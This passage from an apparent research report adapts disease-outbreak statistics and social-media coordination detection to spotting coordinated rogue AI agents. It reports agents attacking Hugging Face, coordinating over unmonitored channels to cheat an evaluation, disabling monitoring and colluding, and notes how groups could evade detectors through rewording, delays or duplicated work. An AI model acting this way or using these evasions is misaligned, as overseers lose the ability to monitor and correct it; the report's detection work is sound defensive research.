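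This last change can make a large difference. Suppose that μ is 11, φ is 3 and the agency wants false alarms in at most 0.5 percent of weeks. If we ignore uncertainty about μ, the original formula would raise an alert at 26 incidents, while the negative binomial limit would require 31. If the counts follow the negative binomial distribution, chance alone would produce 26 or more incidents in about 1.9 percent of weeks, nearly four times the intended rate. The original method can correct for some of these extra false alarms by transforming the counts first. A Poisson limit would raise an alert at 21 incidents, which is far too low.

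Nobody can yet run this method properly on rogue agents. Manifold Security's ledger covers only 15 months, and leaving out the latest 26 weeks would reduce that to about nine months. The ledger averages less than one incident a week, so only a large jump would stand out. A series with 11 incidents a week would probably have to come from developers' own records, including near-misses. But analysts can already use parts of the method, such as the allowance for overdispersion, the reduced weight for past outbreaks and the gap before the current week.

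However, if incidents rise steadily for long enough, the regression's trend term will include a further rise in the baseline. The 26-week gap delays this but doesn't prevent it.

### Looking for clusters in place and time

A national total can hide a local outbreak. Checking every neighborhood separately would find it, but with so many comparisons, some neighborhood will nearly always look unusual by chance. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, offer a solution that doesn't need population data.

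Their method starts by working out how many cases to expect in each area on each day if the areas' shares of the total stayed the same:

expected cases = (all cases in the area) × (all cases that day) / (all cases)

It then examines thousands of overlapping groups of neighboring areas over periods of one to seven days, each ending today. For each group it compares the observed number c with the expected number μ. If C is the total number of cases, the score is

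(c / μ)^c × ((C − c) / (C − μ))^(C − c)

The group with the highest score above expectation is the most suspicious cluster. To test whether chance could explain it, a computer shuffles the dates among the cases, typically 999 times, and records the highest score from each shuffled set. If the real score ranks R among all 1,000 scores, the probability of getting one at least that high by chance is R / 1,000. Because every shuffled set goes through the same search, this probability accounts for the large number of groups examined.

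Kulldorff and colleagues replayed a year of emergency-department visits for diarrhea in New York City as if analyzing them day by day. The strongest signal by patients' home addresses came on February 9, 2002, with 63 cases over two days compared with about 35 expected. A citywide outbreak, probably of rotavirus, began the next day. The researchers used a setting that should have given about one false alarm a year in each of two analyses. The method produced eight signals, of which at most two were false if every signal near a citywide outbreak was a genuine precursor. That assumption is generous, since the researchers already knew when the outbreaks had happened.

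For rogue agents, the "areas" could be types of target, cloud providers or model versions. Suppose 200 incidents occur in a month, 20 of which involve software libraries, and 50 of the 200 fall in the latest week. The expected number of library incidents that week is 20 × 50 / 200 = 5. If 12 occurred, the score would be about 38. The analyst would compare that with the highest scores in the shuffled data.

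The method can't detect an outbreak that starts everywhere at once, because each area's share of cases stays the same. A scan by cloud provider could therefore miss a flawed update that reached every provider on the same day, though a scan by model version might find it. The method is also very sensitive to missing data. The first trials in New York produced several strong false signals because hospitals had sent incomplete records. If a large AI developer stopped reporting for a week, every other developer could seem to have an excess.

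### How well the methods perform

The broadest comparison is by Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*. They simulated weekly counts under 42 combinations of trend, season, average level and variability, and added outbreaks of different sizes. They then ran 21 detection methods on the last 49 weeks of each series. Five of the results are below.

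| Method | False alarms, as a share of weeks without an outbreak | Outbreaks detected at some point | Outbreaks detected in their first week | Outbreak weeks with an alert (sensitivity) | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARS C1 | 6.9% | 66.3% | 57.4% | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| EARS C3 | 7.4% | 54.2% | 8.5% | 35.3% | 24.7% |
| CUSUM | 44.0% | 80.5% | 70.5% | 75.4% | 9.5% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 56.9% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 45.0% |
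| Revised Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% | 20.5% | 58.3% |

No method did well on every measure. The revised Farrington method missed more than half of the outbreaks, and the CUSUM raised false alarms in almost half of the quiet weeks. The CUSUM's high detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because random alerts in 44 percent of weeks would hit about 82 percent of three-week outbreaks at least once. Bédubourg and Le Strat measured the average delay for only two methods, the revised Farrington method (1.23 weeks) and a variant of the CUSUM (1.16 weeks).

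The CUSUM probably did poorly because of its settings. Bédubourg and Le Strat used recommended or default values throughout and caution that the results depend on these values. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, applied a CUSUM to the differences between actual counts and a model's predictions, and it did significantly better than C1, C2 and C3. A CUSUM therefore needs a good prediction of the normal level and a limit chosen for the data.

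Findings also differ on whether a long history helps. Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*, found that methods with short baselines were as sensitive and specific as those that need three to five years of data. In the later simulations, though, the rules of EARS, which Hutwagner had helped to develop, produced far more false alarms than either Farrington method. Short baselines are still the only option for a threat with a short record, but analysts should expect to dismiss most of the alerts.

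*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) used 20 years of real counts from England and Wales, because simulated outbreaks may not resemble real ones. The researchers separated each organism's apparent outbreaks from its background level, moved the outbreaks forward by a year and added them back. In 959 series, the revised Farrington method cut the false-alarm rate from 1.63 to 0.76 percent of weeks, but the share of outbreaks it detected fell from 57 to 51 percent. The same six researchers had designed the revision, yet they reported that it raised the average delay in detecting outbreaks lasting 11 weeks or more from 1.3 weeks to over 2.4. A method that produces fewer false alarms may therefore be slower to detect a long, gradual escalation.

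A longer counting period can also delay detection. In the daily data that Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues simulated, a method designed for daily counts typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than methods that used seven-day totals. The Hugging Face intrusion took about three days, so a weekly count could have shown it only after it was over. Weekly counts can support strategic warning, but tactical warning about fast-moving agents has to come from another source.

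### Allowing for growth in the number of agents

A hospital's catchment population changes slowly, but the number of AI agents at work can grow quickly. More agents will cause more incidents even if each agent is as safe as before. Where possible, analysts should therefore calculate a rate per agent-hour, meaning one agent running for one hour. The revised Farrington method can do this with an extra term for exposure:

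log μ = log(agent-hours) + a + b × week

Suppose agent-hours had been steady during the first seven weeks of the example and then grew by 8 percent a week. If the incident rate per agent-hour did not change, the expected counts for the next five weeks would be 11.9, 12.8, 13.9, 15.0 and 16.2. The actual counts were 13, 14, 15, 15 and 16. If the analyst used these expected counts in place of the fixed mean of 11, the CUSUM would stay at zero throughout. The earlier alarm would have correctly signaled a rise in incidents, but growth in agent-hours would explain all of it.

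A rate can also mislead if its denominator includes the wrong activity. Kulldorff and colleagues warn that a sales promotion or the allergy season can change total pharmacy sales enough to hide a real increase in sales of one kind of medicine, or to create a false one. Similarly, including millions of hours of agents sorting email would dilute a rising incident rate among agents that can run code on the open internet. Rates should therefore compare agents with similar tools and permissions. Model providers could calculate these rates from their usage records, but outsiders would probably have to estimate them from cruder figures. People who respond to incidents still need the raw count, since 16 incidents take more work than 11 however many agents were running.

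Counts also depend on how hard people look, so incident records should note how much material each search covered. In 2011, during Germany's outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, reported cases of another gut infection, campylobacter, rose. According to Salmon and colleagues, this was probably because doctors were ordering more tests, but Germany recorded only positive results, so nobody could adjust for the number of tests.

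### New models and batches of incidents

The release of a new model can change the incident rate overnight. A regression can allow for this with a variable that is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards, much as epidemiologists allow for unusual reporting of infections such as campylobacter at Christmas. The Christmas adjustment corrects for a change in reporting, but a new model may well cause a real rise in rogue behavior. If the variable shows that incidents per agent-hour rose by 80 percent after a release, someone should investigate that increase before anyone accepts it as the new baseline.

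A separate series for each model version would make such changes easier to see. Each new version would start with no history, so analysts would at first need a method that works with a short baseline. Outsiders could rarely build these series because few public disclosures name the exact version.

Incidents also arrive in batches, so the counts are overdispersed. One badly configured test can produce several breaches, and a single run can include several unsanctioned actions, as in AISI's exercises. If events occurred at random and each produced three incidents, the variance of the weekly count would be three times its mean (φ = 3). With that φ and a mean of 11, a negative binomial distribution gives 18 or more incidents in about 13 percent of weeks, so the limit from the first example would produce a false alarm roughly every eight weeks.

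Counting events instead of individual actions would remove much of this extra variation. Raising the limit to allow for it could hide coordination, because some coordinated groups would also produce bursts of incidents. If past bursts came from coordinated agents, a φ estimated from those weeks would make the next such burst look normal. Analysts should investigate large past bursts before using them to set the limit.

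### Separate series for severity and type

A steady total can hide a shift towards more dangerous behavior, as happened with unauthorized communication in one of OpenAI's training runs. Suppose a developer normally records 50 incidents a week, 2 of them severe. One week it records 56, including 8 severe ones. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a total of 56 is unremarkable, but chance would produce 8 or more severe incidents in only about 1 week in 900.

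Analysts can also track the severe share directly. Salmon and colleagues track the share of German salmonella patients who were in hospital, using a CUSUM set to detect a doubling of the odds of being in hospital. The share rises every December even though the number of hospital patients stays about the same. Salmon and colleagues suggest that people with mild infections don't see a doctor over the holidays because they don't need a sick note. The severe share of AI incidents could similarly rise if developers stopped recording trivial cases, so analysts should track both the share and the number of severe incidents.

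The type of incident also matters. An increase in unauthorized purchases of computing power or hidden messages between agents would be more relevant to strategic coordination than an increase in false tips to the police. But each additional series is another source of false alarms. Twenty independent series, each with a false alarm in 0.5 percent of weeks, would together produce about five false alarms a year. A few series chosen in advance are probably more useful than a search through every possible combination, unless the analyst uses a method that corrects for the search, such as the scan statistic.

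### Why an excess doesn't establish coordination

All these methods test whether the number of incidents has changed. An excess could come from coordinated agents, a faulty update, a human attacker, wider deployment, a more thorough search of old logs or chance. Finding that chance would very rarely produce such an excess rules out only chance. It doesn't make coordination more likely than a faulty update, which could produce just as large an excess.

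A coordinated group might also cause no detectable excess. In a record that counts whole events, the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face would add only one to that week's total. A group could also spread out its actions. In the worked example, one extra incident a week would fall within the CUSUM's allowance of 1.5 and might go unnoticed for a long time, though it would add up to 52 incidents in a year. Agents quietly gathering money and servers might do nothing that anyone recorded as an incident until late in the process.

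An unusually low count also deserves attention. Salmon and colleagues note that in disease surveillance it can mean that data have stopped arriving. A week with unusually few AI incidents could mean that agents are behaving better or that the monitoring has stopped working, since AI models have reportedly disabled monitoring before. An analyst can tell these apart by checking whether logs are still arriving at their normal volume.

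## Testing whether online accounts that look independent are coordinated

Counting incidents can show that something has changed, but an analyst has to compare the actors with one another to find out whether the incidents are connected. Social media researchers have the most practice at this because they have spent years looking for accounts that pose as unconnected people while working as a group.

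### Facebook's term

Coordinated inauthentic behavior is when online accounts act together while posing as independent people. The term comes from Facebook. On July 31, Facebook (2018) applied it to 32 pages and accounts it was shutting down without saying who was behind them. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defines it as coordinated efforts to "manipulate public debate for a strategic goal" in which fake accounts are central. According to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021), the company had by then reported more than 150 such campaigns in over 50 countries.

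Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia*, stressed that Facebook removed accounts for their behavior, not for what they posted. The company could therefore act before it knew who ran the accounts or whether their claims were false. He described two operations that originated in Russia and used similar tactics, but Facebook found no links between them. Similar methods alone don't establish that two groups have the same organizer.

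### The standard procedure

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method that most later work resembles. With a null model added, it has six steps:

1. Choose a trace, meaning a record of behavior that independent people would seldom have in common. It might be shared links, near-identical text, the same images, posting times, or usernames that pass from one account to another. Drop accounts with too little activity to judge.
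2. List which accounts left which traces, and give popular items less weight, since it isn't suspicious for two people to share a famous article.
3. Link accounts according to how similar their lists are. A common measure is cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts that shared the same items in the same proportions.
4. Compare each link with a null model, which describes how similar the accounts would be if they acted independently. Keep only the links that would be improbable under it.
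5. Look for clusters among the remaining links.
6. Have people read what the accounts in each cluster posted.

Pacheco and colleagues left to future work a null model of how similar independent accounts would look by chance. In three of their five case studies, they kept the 0.5 or 1 percent of links that joined the most similar accounts. This rule is easy to apply, but it always keeps some links, even if every account is independent.

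The last step matters because the method finds accounts acting together but doesn't explain why. In one case study, the researchers looked for Twitter accounts that had taken over each other's usernames. They found six accounts that shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and were apparently trying to raise money from both sides. In another, they linked accounts that posted the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day during the 2018 US midterm campaign. The largest cluster on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that sent a message to President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. These accounts were acting together, but many may have belonged to real people who had chosen to use the app.

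### Why rare coincidences are common

Suppose 100,000 accounts each share 20 links picked at random from a list of 10,000. Two accounts have only 0.04 links in common on average, so a pair with three or more looks suspicious. The chance of this is about 1 in 130,000 for a given pair. But 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs, so about 38,000 pairs would be flagged even though no accounts were coordinated.

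| Links in common | Pairs expected by chance (exact calculation) |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | 38,000 |
| 4 or more | 276 |
| 5 or more | 1.4 |
| 6 or more | 0.005 |

Statisticians call this the multiple-comparison problem. The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of pairs grows, which here means about six shared links. That would miss real groups whose members have only three or four links in common. Examining groups instead of pairs can catch some of these groups. In the same example, the chance that any four accounts would all share the same three links by coincidence is about 1 in 650.

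These figures assume that every link is equally popular, which is never true. If each account took half of its 20 links from the 100 most popular ones, about 6 percent of all pairs would share at least three links. That is roughly 300 million pairs of independent accounts, and many of them would form large clusters.

News also aligns the timing of posts. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends, memes and hashtags often align people's behavior without any deliberate strategy. News sites' share buttons also produce identical messages from people who have never met. For *TeleTwin* (2026), Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. On June 13, 2025, the first day of that year's war between Iran and Israel,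 the channels posted about ten times as many messages on the region's conflicts as on a typical day that summer. Even in ordinary periods, about one forwarded message in ten appeared within roughly two minutes of the original. A rule that treated quick repetition as proof of coordination would flag a lot of normal news-sharing.

### Tests against known state campaigns

To measure how well these methods work, researchers need to know which accounts were coordinated. Many rely on tweets that Twitter released to researchers from accounts it had suspended and tied to state campaigns. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) used this archive to study campaigns from China, Cuba, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, and from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates combined. The data contained 49 million tweets. For comparison, the study included ordinary users who had posted the same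 hashtags in the same periods.

Each method's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen campaign account above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would score 0.5. With the settings from earlier studies, the method that keeps only the strongest links scored between 0.47 and 0.61 on average, depending on the trace. Tuning the settings on the labelled data raised this to between 0.52 and 0.72.

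Two changes helped more, together raising the average AUC to 0.83. The researchers looked for accounts that resembled many others, even weakly, instead of pairs that resembled each other strongly. They also connected two accounts if they matched on any of five traces. Combining traces helped because campaigns behave differently. Rapid retweeting connected 71 percent of the Cuban campaign's accounts to at least one other account, but only 12 percent of the Chinese campaign's. Shared links connected 44 percent of the Cuban accounts and 77 percent of the Chinese ones.

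A wider comparison supports this. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, tested 20 methods on 26 labelled campaigns. Methods that used a single trace did badly whenever a campaign didn't rely on that trace, and simply matching retweets failed on the Iranian campaigns. Their own method, which combined four traces, ranked first on a measure they had devised, but an older method that looks for synchronized mentions of other accounts did slightly better across all six measures.

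These results probably overstate how well the methods work. Twitter hasn't explained exactly how it identified the campaigns, and the archive contains only the accounts it caught. If Twitter found them partly through shared behavior, a method that looks for shared behavior will find them again. The data also include far less material from ordinary users. In the Chinese data, campaign accounts averaged about 2,700 tweets each and ordinary users about 46, because the researchers who compiled the comparison group took at most 100 tweets from each user. A method could therefore do well partly by separating accounts with many tweets in the data from accounts with few.

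Campaign accounts were also unrealistically common in the Egyptian and Emirati data, at 240 of 610 accounts. They would be far rarer on a whole platform, so a larger share of flagged accounts would be innocent. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that known patterns reliably separated campaigns from ordinary activity, but that detection worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of campaign and on legitimate communities.

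*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) proposes harder tests. The comparison group would be users who post as often as bots but show no signs of coordination. Researchers would also train a method on past data and test it on later data, or train it on one platform and test it on another.

### The choice of null model

How unlikely a coincidence looks depends on what the analyst considers normal. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) measured how much this matters, using the same 26 campaigns. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same item, such as a hashtag, they measured the average time between one account's action and the other's next one. They then generated 100 sets of random times under a null model and counted how often the average gap was at least as short, which gave each pair a p-value, the probability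 of such close timing if the accounts were independent.

They repeated the analysis with four null models. For each model, they estimated how many networks had a campaign signal strong enough for a fast statistical test to detect. Most of the networks covered one trace in one campaign.

| What the null model treats as normal | Networks where detection should be easy |
|---|---|
| Actions spread evenly over the whole period | 84% |
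| Actions spread evenly over each account's own active period | 81% |
| Each account's usual days and hours | 54% |
| The rise and fall in each item's popularity | 36% |

A null model that accounts for more of the timing produces fewer false links between ordinary users, but it can also miss the campaign by treating its timing as normal. The popularity model had an extreme form of this problem. Many items in the sampled data had exactly two users, so the baseline for each of those items came entirely from the two users' own actions, which could never look surprising against it.

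The two simplest models recovered the campaigns best, but Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä suspect that this is an artifact of the data. The labelled accounts made little effort to hide by matching the timing of ordinary users, possibly because Twitter never caught the ones that did.

Finding a dense cluster of accounts is weak evidence of a campaign, even when the cluster passes a significance test. Under the null model based on usual days and hours, the theory predicted that detection would be difficult or impossible in 75 networks. A search still found a cluster denser than chance would explain in 68 of them, but the cluster matched the real campaign better than a random choice of accounts in only 23. Most of the other clusters were presumably dense for reasons that the null model left out.

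The same paper calculates how strong a signal must be for a group of k accounts among n. Each pair scores −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts, and the signal is the average score within the group. No test is reliable below roughly

√(2 ln(n / k) / (k − 1))

unless the group is very large, when a different formula applies. The paper's fast tests work above the smaller of

√n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

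For 100,000 accounts, the formulas give these values:

| Accounts in the group | No test is reliable below | Fast tests work above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

A signal of 3.2 means that a typical pair in the smaller group has a p-value of about 0.015. For the larger group, a typical p-value of 0.32 is enough, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts. Analysts can therefore detect a large group from many coincidences that are each unremarkable, but they need much stronger evidence from each pair to detect a small group. These limits are idealized because they assume that every pair can be tested and that the pairs' scores are independent.

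### Campaigns written by language models

Most of these methods look for similar behavior, but a language model can easily vary its text. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

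Nobody has a reliable list of such swarms on real platforms, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis added their own campaigns to the real Telegram data. A language model wrote the posts of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Each channel imitated a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day, along with either one or four posts pushing a fictional story. The researchers knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign, so they could test five detectors without depending on a platform's labels.

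| What the detector looks for | AUC on a campaign it suits | Change in the campaign | AUC after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect | Each channel rewords the post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Perfect | Posts carry no link | No better than chance |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Channels post over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 | Vague stories without distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 |
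| Similar meaning | 1.00 | Vague stories, posted once a day | 0.87–0.94 |

The first three detectors failed against changes that would take an operator almost no effort. The last one uses a model to compare the meaning of posts, including between English and Russian. It found every campaign that posted its story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

The quiet campaigns were much harder to find than an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94 suggests. An analyst who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. In the hardest case, where each channel told the story in a different borrowed voice, catching 80 percent of the campaign channels meant wrongly flagging 16.6 percent of the real ones. With 10 invented campaign channels and 195 real channels, that would mean catching 8 campaign channels and wrongly flagging about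 32 real ones.

The errors also affected some groups of channels more than others. In the hardest case, the detector flagged 29 percent of the channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector for similar wording had a different bias, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels during the war. Channels that relay the same sources look coordinated, and which channels look coordinated depends on the events and the trace being examined.

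In another experiment, the researchers replaced most of the real channels with 100 simulated ones, all written by a single language model. Detection became much less accurate, with an AUC of about 0.6 even for the detector that compares meaning. That detector's score showed the simulated channels were already about 40 times more alike than the real ones, so a campaign no longer stood out. Some simulated channels also repeated the campaign's stories after reading them, and several of these were among the false alarms, so a channel that a campaign has influenced can look much like one of its members.

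These experiments show that a quiet campaign can already evade every detector Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried, at least when an analyst has time to check only a few channels. The experiments used only one language model and channels with two weeks of history, so they can't show how well a patient operator would do with older accounts.

Researchers have proposed several signals that don't depend on similar posts:

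- Coordinated accounts adjust their posting intervals and language to blend in, and *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) proposes treating such changes as evidence.
- *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) suggests studying how a group divides its work, and whether the division changes after a platform removes some of its accounts. This might also help distinguish a largely autonomous swarm from a campaign that people direct.
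- Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend studying accounts' histories, their changing positions in the network and who influences whom.

Investigators could also look for shifts in opinion across the whole discussion. In simulations described in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), adding 80 AI agents that argued against capitalism raised the share of opposing views by 33 percent, although each message looked ordinary. The same approach raised opposition to abortion by 12.5 percent. But a real shift in opinion could have many other causes, so this signal would be hard to use alone.

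### Whether coordination or deception matters

Facebook's definition requires both coordination and fake accounts, and people disagree about which should count. The statistical methods measure only coordination. Pacheco and colleagues say their method doesn't reveal whether a group is authentic or what it intends, and they point out that members of social movements coordinate their hashtags to draw attention to a cause. If coordination were enough to justify removal, platforms could silence protesters, which is a strong reason to require deception as well.

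Deception is hard to establish from outside, and checking for fake accounts is an imperfect test for it. Pacheco and colleagues cite news reports of a coordinated network of teenagers who posted false stories about an election. The teenagers were real people, but readers could easily have mistaken their organized effort for spontaneous opinion. A platform can look for evidence in login records and ownership details that outsiders never see, so its decisions are hard to check. *Hoodwinked 2* (2020), from the disinformation research group ISD, described Facebook's policy as "still somewhat cloaked in mystery".

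A platform should have to show deception before it punishes accounts, but an analyst who wants early warning should care about coordination first, since a group can be dangerous even if its members don't pretend to be independent. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, organized themselves on a message board without posing as independent people.

### What rogue-agent data may lack

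These methods need repeated behavior from each actor. Depending on the case, Pacheco and colleagues excluded accounts with fewer than five tweets containing images, fewer than eight tweets, or fewer than ten retweets. A rogue agent may appear in the public record only once, and its instance may end with its task. If the next instance uses a new account, nobody can build up a history of the agent's behavior. Manifold Security's ledger of 59 incidents has few enough pairs to compare that chance matches are manageable, but too little information about each actor to measure similarity well.

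Analysts also need a comparison group, because incident records describe agents that misbehaved and leave out the many that did similar work without trouble. Without those, an analyst can't tell whether two agents are unusually alike or just share a model. The Telegram simulation suggests that the similarity from sharing a model could be very large.

Labelled examples are even scarcer. Twitter's archive contains more than 141 datasets, but investigators have documented only a few cases of local coordination among rogue agents and none of strategic coordination. A method tuned on the Hugging Face agents might learn to recognize agents that are trying to pass a test.

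Developers, model providers and cloud companies are better placed to use these methods. Their records cover many accounts over long periods, including well-behaved ones, so they could supply both the histories and the comparison group. The companies would still have to combine their records to find a group that had spread across several of them.

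## Signs that would separate coordinated AI agents from independent ones

Even a company with complete records would need to know which signs of coordination to look for. Similar behavior is the most obvious sign but one of the weakest. Ten agents that pick the same target, use the same tools and give the same excuse may be working together, or they may be copies of one model that have never had any contact.

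### Why copies of a model act alike

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same choices when they face the same task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten agents each rent a server and all ten use the same one of 50 hosting companies. If each agent chose independently and was equally likely to pick any company, the chance of this would be about 1 in 2 quadrillion. But copies of a model may tend to pick the same company. If each copy picks one particular company 80 percent of the time, all ten will pick it in about 11 percent of cases without any contact. Even if coordinated agents always shared a company, a match would then be only about 9 times more likely with coordination than without it. If each copy picked that company 95 percent of the time, a match would be only 1.7 times more likely with coordination.

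Agents that run on different models can also resemble each other, because developers train their models on much of the same text. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

Independent agents can settle on a common plan. In 1960, the strategist Thomas Schelling described how people coordinate without communicating by converging on an obvious choice. He asked 42 people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner they couldn't talk to, and 36 said heads. Two of the 42 picked at random would match about three quarters of the time. Software agents can do something similar. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which pricing agents built on language models settled on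 prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

If several agents looking for a place to leave notes all choose the most obvious shared folder, that is only weak evidence of earlier contact, because each could have chosen it independently. It is much stronger evidence if they match on something arbitrary, such as a meaningless file name.

### Comparing agents with isolated copies

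To estimate how similarly copies of a model would act without communicating, a developer can run many isolated copies of the version involved in an incident, give them the same task, tools and starting information, and count how often they do the same thing.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 12 of 20 agents in an incident used the same email provider and gave a folder the same odd name. If 55 percent of isolated copies choose that provider, about 11 of the 20 agents would have chosen it without coordinating. But if none of 1,000 isolated copies uses the folder name, the true rate is probably below 0.3 percent, and coincidence is very unlikely to explain why 12 agents used it.

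The agents could still have taken the name from a web page they had all read, which would be a common cause, so the isolated copies need to see the same material as the original agents. A developer could also re-run the incident with the suspected channel cut off. If the agents still behave the same way, messages through it probably weren't guiding them. Anthropic has re-run Mythos 5 from partway through an incident, so this kind of test is practical for a developer, though seldom for outsiders.

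*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) made a related comparison using a method that reads a model's internal activity to list the words it is disposed to say at a given moment. The paper tested groups of four agents, two of which had secret instructions to collude. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders had words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse on their lists, as did 33 of 100 copies with honest instructions. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 2.6.

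The researchers then looked for such words that two agents used and the other two didn't. The colluding pair shared one in 35 of 50 runs, while some pair did in only 4 of 50 honest runs, a ratio of almost 9. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because one counts agents and the other counts runs, but they illustrate the benefit of subtracting what all the copies have in common.

A detector based on this idea had an average AUC of 0.921 across four models when the agents shared a role. The AUC fell to 0.519, close to random guessing, when agents had different roles, such as one developer and three reviewers. Honest agents with related roles also share ideas that the others lack. The detector had only one observation of each agent in those scenarios, so role differences may not explain the whole drop. Still, a comparison group should match the suspected agents in role as well as model.

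### Messages, divided work and sacrifices

The most direct sign is a shared communication channel. Agents leave messages where other agents can read them, such as on a wiki or in a code repository, and the readers then act on those messages. The channel's host and any developer that reads its agents' transcripts are well placed to notice this. Agents used such channels in the Hugging Face case, on the German wiki and in AISI's tests. Molinari and Bettineschi also mention a September 2026 case in which 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated over an unmonitored channel to cheat on an evaluation.

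If agents act on each other's messages, independent faults are no longer a good explanation. Human direction remains a good one, because a person running a swarm needs some way to command it. Many legitimate products also let agents message one another. Agents could move to a private channel or make their messages look ordinary, so failing to find a channel is only weak evidence that they are independent.

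Division of labor, in which agents do different parts of a job and build on each other's results, is better evidence of coordination than resemblance is, because copies with no contact tend to duplicate each other's work. If 20 agents each picked one of a job's 20 parts at random, they would cover about 13 parts on average, and the chance of covering all 20 would be about 1 in 43 million. Copies that favored the same parts would cover even fewer.

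A developer can see which agent did what, but a victim can see how the work was divided only if several parts of it affect the victim's own systems. Before treating a division of labor as a sign of coordination among rogue agents, an analyst should check whether a person or a scheduling program gave the agents different jobs. A group could disguise its division of labor by deliberately duplicating some work, though this would take extra time and computing power.

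Agents may also make sacrifices to help others, as some did in July when they risked their own runs to test something for the group. An independent agent has no obvious reason to do this, but an ordinary fault can make an agent waste its budget, and a model trained to collaborate may make sacrifices for any agent that asks. The evidence of coordination is stronger if the help goes to particular agents and stops when they can no longer use it. Developers can check this in transcripts and budgets. To anyone else, the agent would appear only to have failed, so a group would hardly need to hide the sacrifice.

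### Shared resources and complementary targets

Agents that pool money or computing resources might pay into one account, rent servers for each other or share credentials. Cloud companies, model providers and payment services could see parts of this. But a person directing a swarm of agents would produce the same pattern, and so would an ordinary company paying for its own agents.

If one agent pays for another's server, that is hard to explain unless the two are connected. A shared login is weaker evidence of coordination, because copies of one model may separately find the same exposed password. A group could spread its resources over many accounts, but each new account and transfer would leave another record.

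One specialist interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues suggested that agents might use blockchains for payments or coordination, but warned that analysts could read too much into what those transactions reveal about a particular agent. The researchers also list agents' finances as an area needing more work, because stolen computing power, misused company accounts and pseudonymous payments would each leave different traces.

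Targets are complementary when access to one makes access to another more valuable. For example, one agent might take over a programmer's account while another breaks into the system that approves the programmer's software. Each victim would see only its own break-in, so somebody would have to combine their reports to find the connection. An interviewee in the same study imagined a version of this in which copies of one model, inside and outside an organization, work together to extract information.

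People can easily find such connections afterwards, even between unrelated incidents. If an analyst could tell a plausible story about 1 percent of the 1,711 possible pairs of incidents in Manifold Security's ledger, she would find about 17 "complementary" pairs by chance. She can reduce this risk by listing dangerous combinations before looking at the incidents. A human attacker would also choose complementary targets. A group of agents could easily obscure the pattern by waiting between attacks or adding irrelevant ones.

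### Sudden changes, persistence and silence

If hundreds of agents change tactics in the same minute, a model or cloud provider may see a sharp break in its usage records. The agents could be responding to an order, but a software update, an expired password or an outage that affected all of them would explain the change just as well. An outside process may also explain why so many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped together in July.

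When a group of agents suddenly changes its behavior, an analyst can check whether agents on the same model that had no contact with the group changed too. If the change instead spread from agent to agent, with each one switching after it received a message, coordination would be a better explanation than the shared model. A coordinated group could avoid a sudden change by adding random delays.

It is more worrying if an organization shuts down an agent and another takes over its work, because this suggests a group that doesn't depend on any one member. But the replacement may be a new agent exploiting a flaw that nobody has fixed, or an automatic scheduler may have restarted the job. Coordination is more likely if the replacement continues from a point that only its predecessor had reached than if it starts from scratch.

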